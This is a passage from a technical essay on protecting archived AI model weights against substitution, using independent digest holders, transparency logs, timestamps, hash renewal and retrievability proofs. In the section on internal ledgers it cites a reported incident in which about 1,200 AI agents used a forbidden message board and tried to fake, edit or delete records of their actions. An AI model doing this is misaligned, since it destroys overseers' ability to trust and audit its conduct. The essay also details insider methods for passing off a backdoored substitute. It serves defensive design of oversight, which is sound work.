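Holders share management if anyone can give orders to several of them. The British Library set up its digital archive so that no single administrator can affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues think this probably works better than requiring two administrators to approve every dangerous action, because in a crisis both are likely to make the same mistake. Common owners matter as much as common administrators, so the shared parent of Sigsum's three witness companies is a weakness. transparency.dev distinguishes the number of witnesses in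 a network from the number of "reputational units", the separate teams behind them.

Jurisdiction matters because a court or government can give orders to every holder in its territory. A public body also answers to its own government. Baker and colleagues mention cases in which officials "sanitized" US government websites to match the administration's views. A national archive may be out of an AI company's reach and still be a poor place for the only copy of a digest if the government has an interest in the model.

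Whoever pays a holder can threaten to stop, and some of these ties are easy to overlook. IPng Networks runs its own logs, partly with a program called Sunlight. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that also operates logs, sponsored Sunlight's development. Both depend on somebody continuing to maintain the program, though the sponsorship gives Let's Encrypt no power over IPng's records.

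Hosting includes the building, the power supply and the cloud provider. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data center in New York, its work switched correctly to a second center across the river. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second center, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

Holders that run the same software share its flaws. Suvorov (2026) reported in *Static CT Logs* that most of the newer-style certificate logs he had tested used either Sunlight or TesseraCT. The designers of LOCKSS, the library preservation system, wanted to avoid this. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) assume that each library runs one of several independently written versions of the program.

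A developer can check for overlaps by listing the holders in a table. Here is an invented example with five separate organizations:

| Holder | Country | Who pays | Where the record is | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm's log | US | The developer | Cloud provider A | Program X |
| Software foundation's log | US | Donors | Cloud provider A | Program X |
| Network company's log | Sweden | The company | Its own servers | Program X |
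| National archive | UK | The government | Its own building | None, on paper |
| University library | Canada | The university | Its own servers | Program Y |

A US court can reach two records, as can an administrator at cloud provider A. The developer can use money to reach one. But an intruder who finds a flaw in program X can reach three, so these holders are not independent under the three-of-five rule. If the Swedish company switches to another program, no single cause will reach three records. An attacker can still combine causes, for instance by bribing the cloud administrator and someone in Sweden. The table shows which combinations would be enough.

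### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose an insider can corrupt each of the five holders with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that they can corrupt at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, and five ways to choose four. A rewrite would therefore succeed less than once in a hundred attempts.

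Now add a 2% chance that some common cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, corrupts all five at once:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.028

The risk has more than tripled, and the common cause accounts for about 70% of it. Adding holders barely helps, because the total risk can't fall below the 2% from the common cause. With seven holders, of whom four must agree, the independent part falls to 0.0027, but the total is still about 0.023. Halving the common cause to 1% with the original five holders brings the total down to 0.018.

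These probabilities are illustrative, and a developer will rarely be able to estimate the real ones well. Still, the comparison suggests looking for a shared cause before recruiting a sixth holder. The same applies to threshold signatures, where several parties must cooperate to produce one signature. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that their suitability depends partly on how independent the participants are.

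### Forgery against loss

Holders can also lose their records. If each has a 30% chance of doing so over the archive's life, three or more records disappear with probability of about 0.16, and then no digest can get three confirmations. Requiring fewer confirmations makes this less likely but helps a forger. The table shows both risks for five independent holders:

| Confirmations required | Insider can corrupt enough holders | Too few records survive |
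|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

A common rule for log witnesses is less suitable for storing digests long term. Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes Parakeet, a design for directories of encryption keys in which 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 witnesses must sign each update and up to f may be faulty. With f = 1, three of four witnesses must sign, so signing can continue without one witness, and one faulty witness cannot get two conflicting updates signed. This works well when a signing round takes seconds. But if each holder has a 30% chance of losing its record over decades, there is a 35% chance that fewer than the required three of four records would survive.

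More holders do help against loss. Requiring four confirmations from nine holders, instead of three from five, cuts the chance that too few records survive from 16% to 2.5%. The probability that an insider can corrupt enough holders stays almost the same, at 0.83%. However, four is less than half of nine, so a true and a false digest could each get four confirmations. Researchers would have to ask all nine holders and investigate any conflict.

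Regular checks reduce loss further. Baker and colleagues calculated that data on a mirrored pair of disks had a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years if nobody checked for silent damage. Checking three times a year cut this to 0.8%, but the risk rose to 7.8% when they assumed that one fault made a second fault ten times as likely.

Digest holders could likewise check their records every year and replace any missing ones while other copies survive. Each replacement should include the original signatures and timestamps, because otherwise an insider could destroy a record and offer a false one in its place. Baker and colleagues also warn that organizations typically cover up data loss, so whoever runs the yearly check should ask each holder to produce its record, not just say the record still exists.

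### What one honest record can do

An insider who corrupts three of five holders can get a false digest confirmed, but a researcher who asks all five may still notice. With the same probabilities, each holder has a 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 chance of being honest and still having its record. The chance that none of the five is honest and still has its record is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%, so a researcher who asks them all has a 99% chance of finding at least one genuine record. The 2% chance of a common cause lowers this to 97%.

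One contradicting record shows that something is wrong, but not which digest is right. A single corrupt holder can cause a conflict by lying, so if every disagreement counted as a failed check, that holder could discredit an intact model. The insider has a 41% chance of corrupting at least one of the five holders.

LOCKSS handles disagreement by voting. A library's computer regularly asks a sample of other libraries for hashes of their copies of the same journal. If nearly all match its own copy, it does nothing. If nearly all differ, it fetches a new copy from one of the others, and if the vote is inconclusive, it raises an alarm for a person to investigate. Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker who suddenly gained control of a third of the computers. The attacker's further attacks raised the chance of a reader seeing a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

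Holders of a digest should adopt the alarm but not the automatic repair. If an insider had corrupted four of the five holders, the fifth would be overwhelmingly outvoted, and automatic repair would overwrite the last genuine record. A digest also doesn't need to be repaired quickly. An outvoted holder should keep its record and tell people about the disagreement.

A record with evidence attached can help settle which digest is genuine, as well as reveal a conflict. Suppose that in 2035 four holders name d\* and only a university library names d. If the library also has the company's signature on d and a Bitcoin path from March 2027, and the other four cannot show that d\* existed before 2035, the library's record should prevail. The library can have this evidence only if the developer gave it the signed statement and its timestamps along with the digest.

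### How few organizations run certificate logs

Certificate Transparency depends on a small group of log operators. According to Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Chrome and Firefox each trust seven and Safari trusts eight, and the lists are almost the same. Browsers require receipts from two different operators, but an attacker can choose which two, so Treitz concludes that at least six of the seven, or seven of the eight, must not collude with the attacker.

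Such a rule becomes weaker as the list grows. If each of eight operators is corruptible with probability 0.1, the chance that at least two are corruptible is about 19%. If an AI developer instead names two logs at the time of archiving and researchers require both, the insider must corrupt those two operators, and the chance that both are corruptible is 1%. However, if either log is lost, the rule cannot be met unless the developer has saved the proofs.

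In practice, certificate authorities use even fewer operators. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the receipts in newly issued certificates. Let's Encrypt was apparently the only authority that spread its certificates evenly among the usable logs, while the others mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Some of this is left over from when browsers required a Google log. An engineer at Google's certificate authority replied that its submission software needed an update now that the requirement is gone.

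DigiCert and Sectigo are certificate authorities too. Valsorda found that DigiCert used Google's logs and its own, while Sectigo used one of Google's and one of its own. Both choices satisfy Mozilla's rule, which Wilson (2025) summarizes in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* as requiring receipts from distinct log operators. But only one of the two operators is independent of the company that issued the certificate. Researchers checking a model should not count a log run by the model's developer as an outside record, which excludes Google's logs for Google's models.

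The choice can temporarily become even smaller because operators start new logs for each period in which certificates expire. In November 2025, *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (Stradling, 2025) pointed out that Apple listed only Sectigo's logs as usable for 2027, apart from two operators' logs that covered only the first days or weeks of the year. Several other operators were waiting for approval. A model developer can wait a month for a second operator, as long as someone else anchors the digest in the meantime.

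### An insider at the regulator

Verifying organizations have insiders of their own. Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician in the electronic division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. The board's agents used laptops to check that slot machines worked correctly. Harris secretly wrote a program for these laptops that installed a cheat whenever an agent connected one to a machine. From then on, the machine would pay a jackpot after a particular sequence of coins. The Las Vegas Sun's *slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that prosecutors used tax forms to estimate the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, but nobody knows the real total.

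Harris was first arrested in January 1995, after an incident in another state. He had also written a program that predicted the results of keno, a lottery-like game, and an accomplice used it to win $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City, New Jersey. Officers arrested the accomplice before the casino paid, and arrested Harris when he landed in Las Vegas. The board sent Nevada's attorney general a detailed account of the slot machine scheme that October, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *harris chronology*. Harris later pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

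The inspections had put the cheat into the machines. Sending more agents would have spread it further, because they all used the same program. If five witnesses check an AI archive with one hashing program, they all depend on whoever can change that program. Harris's cheat also required laptops that could write to the machines, which is another reason for the read-only disks in an archiving ceremony.

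### Copies with several teams in one company

A developer might hope to get independent records without involving outsiders. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) suggests a "model ledger", a Merkle tree with one leaf per checkpoint. When a server loads a model, it hashes the weights and looks up the digest in the ledger. Every system that refers to the ledger also keeps a local list of the hashes it has encountered and periodically checks that they are still in the ledger. An attacker who rewrites the ledger would then have to compromise many systems at once.

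Storing a model's hash on the systems that load it is a good defense against a storage administrator who has no access to the other teams' systems. It does much less against somebody who administers all of them, or who can send one software update to every server. It may also fail for retired models, because the company may have replaced every system that loaded a model by the time the model has been in the archive for ten years.

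AI agents could also reach several internal systems at once. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cites an investigation of a 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to use. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the records of what agents had done. All copies of an internal ledger therefore count as at most one holder under the three-of-five rule, though the ledger is still useful as an early warning.

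### Paid auditors, shared clouds and court orders

An auditor who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to stay silent about a mismatch. Their record is still useful if others hold copies of it. If the auditor signed the digest in 2027 and gave copies to two libraries, anyone with access to those copies could expose a false digest that the auditor signed in 2035. The fee is more dangerous when the auditor keeps the only copy or is the only one who compares it with the weights. The developer could pay for twenty years of checks in advance, through a trustee who cannot take the money back, or let a regulator choose the auditor. It should also avoid paying three of the five holders, since one budget cut could end all three contracts.

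Two logs with different operators may use the same cloud provider. If both operators also keep their signing keys there, an administrator at the provider may be able to alter the records and sign the result. If the keys are kept elsewhere, the administrator can delete the logs but cannot forge new roots. WhatsApp's key directory builds on Parakeet, whose design calls for a network of separate witnesses. According to Fasllija, WhatsApp instead uses a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud that blocks changes for five years. This lock helps against a careless or dishonest employee, but it would expire several times during the life of a model archive, and it depends on one provider. A log operator can avoid that dependence by regularly copying the whole log to a second provider under another administrator.

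A court order to delete records can reach every holder in one country, and holders elsewhere that have offices there. If three of five holders comply, the remaining two can no longer confirm a digest under the three-of-five rule, but they can still contradict a false one, so the order would not help an insider pass off a substitute. A secret order to sign a false record is more worrying. Syta and colleagues designed their large witness groups partly against spy agencies that want to use an organization's signing key without anyone noticing. Their witnesses publicly log each statement they sign, so an agency with the key risks exposure whenever it uses it. It seems sensible for an archive to place at most two of the five holders in any one country and to print the digest in a newspaper, since no court can easily recall the copies from libraries abroad.

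### When the company's leaders decide

The chief executive can order every team in the company to change its copy of the digest, perhaps openly, as a matter of policy. Only outside records would then still show the original digest, and only if the company has no right to change them. Storage contracts often let customers delete or replace what they deposited. A contract with a digest holder should instead let the company add a correction but never withdraw or amend the original.

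The leaders may also choose new holders. In 2035, they could present five respectable organizations that all received d\* that year and truthfully confirm it. To prevent this, the developer should publish the list of holders and the number of required confirmations on the day of archiving, and have the holders keep a copy of both with the digest. Using the digest to select witnesses at random also takes the choice away from the leaders, but these witnesses can still share a host or a program.

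Ownership also changes over time. If the developer buys one of the holders, or an investor buys three of them, the records stay the same but fewer people control them. Whoever runs the yearly check should ask who now owns, pays and hosts each holder. If three of the five share an owner, funder or host, the checker should give copies of the original evidence to additional holders while at least one current holder is still independent of that party.

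## Keeping the evidence valid for decades

Even if the holders of a digest stay honest and independent, a researcher in 2060 may be unable to use their records. Some holders will have closed by then, and the cryptography behind the remaining records will have weakened. Outsiders can guard against closures by copying the evidence before a holder closes. They also need renewal, which means protecting old evidence with a newer cryptographic method before the old one breaks.

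### When a log closes

Certificate logs have short lives by design, since an operator can shut one down once all the certificates in it have expired.

Roos (2026) announced in *DigiCert* on 26 May that the company would turn off a group of old logs nine days later. An archiving project had already copied all but two of them, and Valsorda, who had started the project, asked DigiCert to archive those two. With one day left he asked again, because he could not copy them from outside in time. Each log needed about four million requests, which would take a month and a half at one request per second, the rate he assumed DigiCert would allow.

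DigiCert then postponed the closure of these two logs and raised the limit to five requests per second for each of its servers. By 8 June, Valsorda had downloaded both. One was already on the Internet Archive and the other was still uploading. DigiCert promised to leave more time in future. *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* (Roos and Valsorda, 2026) records that DigiCert had also relaxed its limits for him in January. Both rescues depended on a volunteer happening to notice and on DigiCert being willing to wait.

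Let's Encrypt gave much more notice. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced in August 2025 that its older logs would stop accepting entries on 30 November and close on 28 February 2026. That schedule gives outsiders three months to copy a log that no longer changes.

Valsorda's software, described in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025), makes such a copy by downloading the entries, rebuilding the Merkle tree and packaging everything as tiles, small files that anyone can host. A developer who has lost an inclusion proof can compute a new one from the tiles. But someone who altered an entry in the copy could also rebuild the tree to match, so the copy is convincing only if its root equals one that the operator signed, or that somebody else saved, before the log closed.

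Rescue copies also need someone to keep them. Google used to host copies of many old logs, but *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google would stop hosting them because the Internet Archive now had the data. One large holder replaced another, so the number of copies did not grow. When Valsorda's log Tuscolo2025h2 closed in January 2026, he released its archive as a torrent (Valsorda, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Users download a torrent from one another's computers, so it stays available only while somebody keeps sharing it.

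A model's digest never expires, so a log of models has no natural closing date, but its operator can still run out of money or interest. Before registering a model, a developer should ask the operator for a year's notice of any closure and a period in which the log is frozen but readable. The developer should also save everything on the first day, as if the log were about to close.

### What to save

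A researcher should be able to verify the digest on a computer with no network connection, using only the weights and a folder of saved evidence. For one model, the folder contains:

- the manifest and the hashing rules, including the hash function, shard size, file order and exclusions, plus the salt if the developer published a salted commitment
- the signed statements of the archival witnesses and the auditor
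- each timestamp, with its complete path to a published value and a copy of that value, such as a scan of the newspaper page or the Bitcoin block headers
- the log entry, its inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures
- the public keys of the developer, the log and every witness
- the list of holders and the number of confirmations required
- the source code and written specification of every program needed for the check
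- all later corrections and renewals.

People can easily forget to save the logs' public keys, because anyone can look up a log's key on its website while the log is running. When the log shuts down, the website disappears too. An insider in 2060 could then generate a new key, present it as the old log's key, and sign a false checkpoint with it. The developer can prevent this by putting a list of the keys in the folder and timestamping the list in 2027.

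The specification matters because old programs stop running. Pinto wrote his checker for Bitcoin anchors using only a published text, and somebody in 2060 may have to do the same. A good test is to give the folder to someone who did not help make it and ask them to complete the check offline.

The folder is small enough for every holder of the digest to keep a full copy. A manifest of about 2,300 files takes up a few hundred kilobytes, and the Bitcoin headers take up 80 MB, more than everything else combined. Any parts the developer wants to keep secret, such as the manifest and the salt, can stay with the archival witnesses.

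### If signatures can be forged

Once a signature scheme is broken, someone without the private key can produce valid signatures. An insider could write a statement in a witness's name, date it March 2027 and sign it. A researcher with two conflicting statements could not tell from the signatures which one the witness had signed. Ordinary timestamps from an authority fail in the same way.

The insider can also forge signed log roots. They build a small Merkle tree containing the substitute's digest, d\*, then forge the log's signature on its root and add forged cosignatures dated 2027. The inclusion proof for d\* is valid because it correctly describes the made-up tree. Requiring more witnesses helps only if some of them used a different signature scheme.

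Forged signatures don't affect a digest in a newspaper, a linked timestamp that leads to a printed value, or a path to an old Bitcoin block, because none of them relies on a signature. A single-use seal that the company closed in 2027 also stays closed, because the transaction is buried under years of proof of work. But an open seal is a coin that can be spent with the owner's signature, so a forger could close it over a digest of their choice.

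### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the weaknesses they had found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

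None of these statements names an affected algorithm. Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic curves because a checklist in the NSA's guidance flags P-256 and the family that includes Ed25519, but not RSA, an older scheme. P-256 is the default for many model signatures, and log witnesses commonly use Ed25519.

Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, read the same text more cautiously. The list covers methods outside the NSA's recommended set, and the agency usually recommends only one method of each type, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't necessarily mean it is insecure. He still thought P-256 was "probably bad", because the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems but not P-256, which had been considered the stronger of the two. Web browsers are also moving away from P-256. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate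 authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Garrett pointed out that Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys, and that nobody outside knows what an attack would cost.

The statements do not mention hash functions either, and the checklist covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates. Neither is a reason to conclude that SHA-256 or any other hash function has become weaker.

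An archive can protect its signatures without knowing which schemes are affected. In the method Bayer and colleagues described in 1992, someone timestamps the document D together with its signature σ while only the legitimate signer could have produced σ. If the scheme is broken later, the pair (D, σ) is still good evidence, because a forger could not have made it before the timestamp. For model weights, the developer can timestamp the digest and its signature without reading the weights, as long as the hash function is sound. A Bitcoin timestamp is suitable because it would remain valid after the signature scheme is broken.

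It is harder to say how early a signature must be timestamped. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) raises the possibility that the NSA had found the weaknesses long before and kept them secret. A researcher in 2060 may therefore never learn when forgery first became possible. Timestamping a signature on the day it is made avoids the need to know that date.

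### New signatures for log witnesses

Log witnesses already have a post-quantum option. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* specifies cosignatures using either Ed25519 or ML-DSA-44, a NIST post-quantum standard, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new deployments. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so cosignatures from 15 witnesses add only about 36 KB to a model's evidence.

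TrustFabric, Google's transparency team, reports that its staging witnesses now return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures. Its software for running logs also accepts ML-DSA keys, and the team plans to phase out other signatures eventually. A developer should not yet rely on staging witnesses alone.

Switching a running log to post-quantum signatures takes little work. Each root depends on all earlier entries, so one post-quantum cosignature on the current root also covers a model registered years before. The developer only has to fetch a new inclusion proof that leads to this root.

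However, if witnesses first sign with ML-DSA in 2029, their new cosignatures show only that the entry existed by 2029. To prove that it existed in 2027, the developer must also have timestamped the old checkpoint and cosignatures before anyone could forge them. A closed log cannot get new cosignatures, so someone should print its last root or timestamp it in Bitcoin while the old signatures are still secure.

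### If the hash function weakens

Once people can find collisions in a hash function, new anchors that use it become unreliable, but old ones do not. An insider who learns to find collisions in 2040 would not be able to use them to produce a second file that matches a digest printed in 2027, because that would take a second-preimage attack.

Once collisions in a log's hash function become practical, new entries are unsafe even if the witnesses are honest. An operator working with the insider can prepare two entries, one with d and one with d\*, that have the same leaf hash. Either entry then fits the tree without changing its root, so witnesses will see nothing wrong and comparing roots will not reveal a split view. A log must therefore replace its hash function before collisions become practical.

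After such a break, the age of a digest matters because a digest from before the break identifies one file, while a later one may match two. An insider with two files that share a digest will want to claim that the digest predates the break. If signatures have also failed, a signed date cannot refute that claim, but a newspaper or an old Bitcoin block can.

Second preimages are much worse. An insider could take any substitute W\*, adjust bytes that the model never reads, and make its digest equal to the one printed in 2027. The newspaper page would still be genuine, but it would no longer identify the original weights. The table compares a signed log root with a printed hash in each case, assuming that both date from 2027:

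| What fails later | Cosigned log root, saved as a file | Hash printed in a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| The log or newspaper closes | Still usable if the public keys are known | Still usable while one library keeps the issue |
| The signature schemes | An insider can forge a rival root with an old date | Unaffected |
| Collision resistance | Still identifies the 2027 file | Still identifies the 2027 file |
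| Second-preimage resistance | A substitute can match | A substitute can match |

A developer who recorded a second digest in 2027, using a hash function of a different design, can fall back on it if the first function is broken. The second digest needs its own anchor that does not depend on the broken function. A SHA3-256 digest printed in plain text meets this condition, but one anchored only by a path of SHA-256 hashes does not, because an insider who can find second preimages for SHA-256 could fit another digest to the path.

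### Renewing a timestamp, and the error of 1991

Suppose a developer stamps a file D in 2027 and receives a certificate C that contains H(D), the digest of D under the hash function H. In 2040, experts begin to doubt H, and the archive wants to protect the evidence with a new function, G.

The 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping the certificate again by the new method, which amounts to submitting

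G(C).

A year later, Bayer and colleagues, among them Haber and Stornetta themselves, called this a mistake. The archive has to stamp the document and the certificate together:

G(D ‖ C).

Stamping both preserves the 2027 date because H was still sound in 2040, so nobody could have made a new file that matched an old certificate. If D matched C then, D must be the file that the developer stamped in 2027. The new timestamp records that both existed in 2040 and fixes the exact contents of D under G. Someone who later breaks H can make other files that match C, but those files will not match the new timestamp.

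If the archive stamps only C, the connection between the certificate and the file still depends on H. An insider who discovers how to find collisions before anyone else can exploit this:

1. In 2034, they build a harmless model A and a backdoored model B with H(A) = H(B).
2. An auditor tests A, and the timestamping service issues a certificate C for H(A).
3. In 2040, the archive renews C alone.
4. In 2050, the insider replaces A with B.

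B matches the certificate, and the certificate matches its renewal. If the archive had renewed A and C together, B would have failed in 2050, because G(B) differs from G(A). But the insider could still have swapped the files before the 2040 renewal, because B would have passed the check under H. Renewing both therefore gives full protection only if the archive does it before anyone can find collisions in H.

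This attack doesn't work on a model that the developer stamped in 2027, before anyone could find collisions, so the insider needs a second preimage. Once they can find one, a certificate renewed without the file is worthless for every model in the archive.

An archive can easily repeat the 1991 error with model weights by treating the manifest as the document to timestamp. The manifest is a list of digests under H. If the archive hashes only the manifest with G, and not the weights themselves, an insider who can break H can still replace the weight files. Signing the old root with ML-DSA or copying it into a new log has the same limitation. These steps are enough when only signatures are weakening.

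### Reading the whole archive again

Replacing the hash function therefore requires someone to read every byte of the weights. The archive can renew a model as follows:

1. Get the 2027 digest from its outside holders, not from the archive's own records.
2. Decrypt and read every file once, passing each block of data to both H and G.
3. Compare the root under H with the 2027 digest. If they differ, stop and look for an intact backup.
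4. Put the old evidence into one file, E, and compute G(root_G ‖ G(E)), where root_G is the new root of the weights.
5. Anchor this value with several independent holders, using current signature schemes.
6. Register root_G in the log as an additional digest for the same model, and keep the old entry.

The archive must run the check in step 3 before it anchors the new digest. Otherwise it may give a damaged or substituted file a new reference value, and the file will then pass every later check.

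A machine as fast as the one in the archiving ceremony would need a little over five days to read a hundred models the size of Llama-3.1-405B. Renewal takes little computing, but each one again exposes decrypted weights to the people and machines in the room.

Renewal also gives an insider an opportunity they have not had since the original archiving, because someone has to compute a new reference digest from files that only the company has. An insider who runs the renewal can let one program check the genuine weights W under H, then switch to W\* before a second program computes the digest under G. The company then anchors the digest of W\*, and the published record shows a successful renewal.

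Reading each block only once closes this gap, as long as nobody has tampered with the program. An outside witness should therefore run their own program on their own machine, as at the first ceremony. The witness then signs one statement that names both roots and confirms that they came from the same files.

If the insider succeeds anyway, outsiders can still discover the swap until second preimages for H become feasible, because W\* matches the new digest but not the old one. Researchers should therefore keep checking both digests after a renewal. It would also be sensible for a different witness to repeat the double check a year later, because it can't expose the fraud once H has failed completely.

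An insider can also benefit from delay. If the company postpones the renewal until H is broken, it can present any file and blame the break for the missing proof. The archive's rules should set a renewal deadline in advance and treat any model whose renewal is late as unverified from that date on.

Upgrading too quickly is also dangerous. Soghoian worries that panic over the December 2026 announcements will lead to upgrades without the planning and testing they need. A company that has to re-encrypt its archive, replace its keys and rehash its models within a few months may be tempted to skip the comparison with the old digest. Recording two digests from the start gives it more time, since the second still works while the company replaces the first.

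How much warning an archive will get is uncertain. The move away from SHA-1 took years, while Anthropic and OpenAI now want to finish their own migration in about six months, and sooner for critical systems.

### Evidence records under RFC 4998

A 2007 internet standard, *Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998), already defines a file format for renewable evidence. An evidence record contains a document's timestamps in order and can also hold the certificates and other data needed to check them later. The standard distinguishes two kinds of renewal.

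In a timestamp renewal, the archive gets a new timestamp over the previous one without having to read the documents. This is enough when the signature on the old timestamp is getting weak but its hash function is still sound.

When the hash function itself is weakening, the archive carries out a hash-tree renewal. It hashes the document D and the sequence of earlier timestamps T with the new function, and combines the results:

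leaf = G(G(D) ‖ G(T))

This is the joint renewal that Bayer and colleagues called for. The archive puts the hashes of many documents in a Merkle tree and timestamps only the root, so a company with a hundred models can renew them all with one signature. To verify a record, a checker starts with the oldest timestamp and confirms that each one was still secure when the archive added the next. RFC 4998 also advises archives to keep two records in parallel, with different algorithms and different timestamping authorities, in case one algorithm fails without warning.

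The standard normally uses RFC 3161 timestamps, which are issued by an authority. A developer who wants protection against a bribed authority should also print the root of each renewal tree in a newspaper or timestamp it in Bitcoin.

The format doesn't specify who reads the files during a hash-tree renewal, so a company that carries one out alone can produce a flawless evidence record for W\*. An outside witness therefore needs to be present each time the archive changes its hash function. Timestamp renewals can run automatically because they don't require reading the weights.

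## Checking secret weights against the anchored digest

Anyone with a copy of an open model can hash it and compare the result with the anchored digest. If the weights are secret, the developer must either let an auditor read them or provide evidence that people can check without seeing the weights.

### Hashing the archive on site

The most thorough check is for an auditor to repeat the hashing from the archiving ceremony, with the same precautions. By now, though, an insider may have swapped the weights and have a reason to steer the auditor towards a particular file. The auditor, who should not depend on the company's fees, needs to control:

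- the reference values, which they collect from the outside holders before the visit, including the salt if the developer published a salted commitment
- the hashing program and the computer it runs on
- the choice of copy, which they make on the day from a list of every place where the company keeps the weights
- the route by which the data travels from the disk to the program.

Suppose the archive's disks hold the substitute W\*, while the insider keeps the genuine weights W on another server. If the auditor requests the files through the company's storage software, the insider can make the software deliver W instead. The auditor should therefore connect the disks to their own machine and decrypt the files there, using a key that the company enters. If the company rents cloud storage, the auditor can download the encrypted files directly from the provider.

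An insider who knows the date of the visit can also copy W back onto the disks the night before, so some visits should be unannounced.

### Proofs of retrievability

A company is unlikely to let an auditor in every week. Cryptographers have designed remote checks for a similar situation, in which a customer stores a file with another company and wants to know that it is still there. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a way for the customer to test random blocks of the file without retrieving it. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2013) defines a proof of retrievability, a short proof that an archive still has enough data for the customer to recover the whole file.

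*Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) describes a simple scheme of this kind. The customer splits the file into blocks m₁ to mₙ and computes a tag for each one:

σⱼ = α·mⱼ + rⱼ

Only the customer knows the numbers α and rⱼ. The storage company receives the blocks and the tags. A check then has three steps:

1. The customer sends a challenge, which consists of some random block numbers j and a random multiplier vⱼ for each.
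2. The storage company responds with two sums over those blocks, β = Σ vⱼ·mⱼ and σ = Σ vⱼ·σⱼ.
3. The customer accepts if σ = α·β + Σ vⱼ·rⱼ.

For example, let α = 3, the first and third blocks be m₁ = 5 and m₃ = 7, and r₁ = 4 and r₃ = 1. The blocks' tags are then 19 and 22. The customer challenges both blocks with the multipliers 2 and 5, so the storage company returns β = 2·5 + 5·7 = 45 and σ = 2·19 + 5·22 = 148. The customer computes 3·45 + 2·4 + 5·1 = 148 and accepts. If someone has changed m₃ to 8, β becomes 50, and the customer gets 163 instead of 148. To make a valid tag for the new block, the storage company would have to know α, and real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

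The scheme assumes an honest customer and a storage company that may cheat. An AI company that archives its own model plays both roles, so an insider who knows α can compute valid tags for a substitute. An archival witness can solve this problem by computing the tags and keeping the secret numbers outside the company. The witness's machine already has to read every byte at the ceremony, so it can compute the tags in the same pass.

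The post *Proof of retention* proposes regular proofs of this kind for retired models. It describes them as safer than escrow because nobody has to make another copy of the weights, though a file of zeros would also pass.

The company must not choose its own challenges, because it could then keep only the blocks of weights it plans to check. The challenge could instead come from the hash of the first Bitcoin block after an agreed date, which is public but unpredictable.

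The responses must also keep the weights secret. In the simple scheme, each β is a known combination of certain blocks, so someone who collects enough of these for the same blocks can solve for their contents. The post assumes proofs that reveal nothing about the file, which requires zero-knowledge proofs. These show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A zero-knowledge proof can also use the anchored digest directly, without tags. The company proves that it knows the blocks at the challenged positions and that their Merkle paths lead to the anchored root. Proving this takes much less computation for a 4 KB block than for a 1 GB shard, so a developer who plans to publish such proofs should also anchor the root of a tree with small blocks.

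### How much random checks miss

If an insider has altered a fraction f of the blocks, n random checks all miss the change with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A 2 TB file has about 488 million blocks of 4 KB:

| Altered blocks | Chance that 459 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |
| One block | about 1 in a million | about 483 million |

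Like spot checks of whole shards, these checks readily expose a separately trained substitute, because it differs from the original in practically every block, but they seldom catch a small, deliberate edit. A single block holds 2,048 weights of 16 bits each, and if the insider alters only one block, 459 checks every day for thirty years would have only about a 1% chance of hitting it. If the edit spans a thousand blocks, one round of 459 checks still misses it 99.9% of the time.

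Error-correcting codes make sampling more useful, as *An Efficient Secure Distributed Cloud Storage for Append-only Data* (2018) explains. Before computing the tags, the customer adds redundant blocks calculated from the data. Suppose these allow the customer to rebuild the file after losing any 1% of its blocks. To destroy any of the data permanently, someone would have to ruin more than 1% of the blocks, and 459 checks would detect that with 99% probability. Passing all 459 checks is good evidence that the original file is recoverable.

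Encoding groups of blocks separately is more practical for very large files. The archive then has to hide which blocks belong together, because an insider who knew this could target a single group and ruin it.

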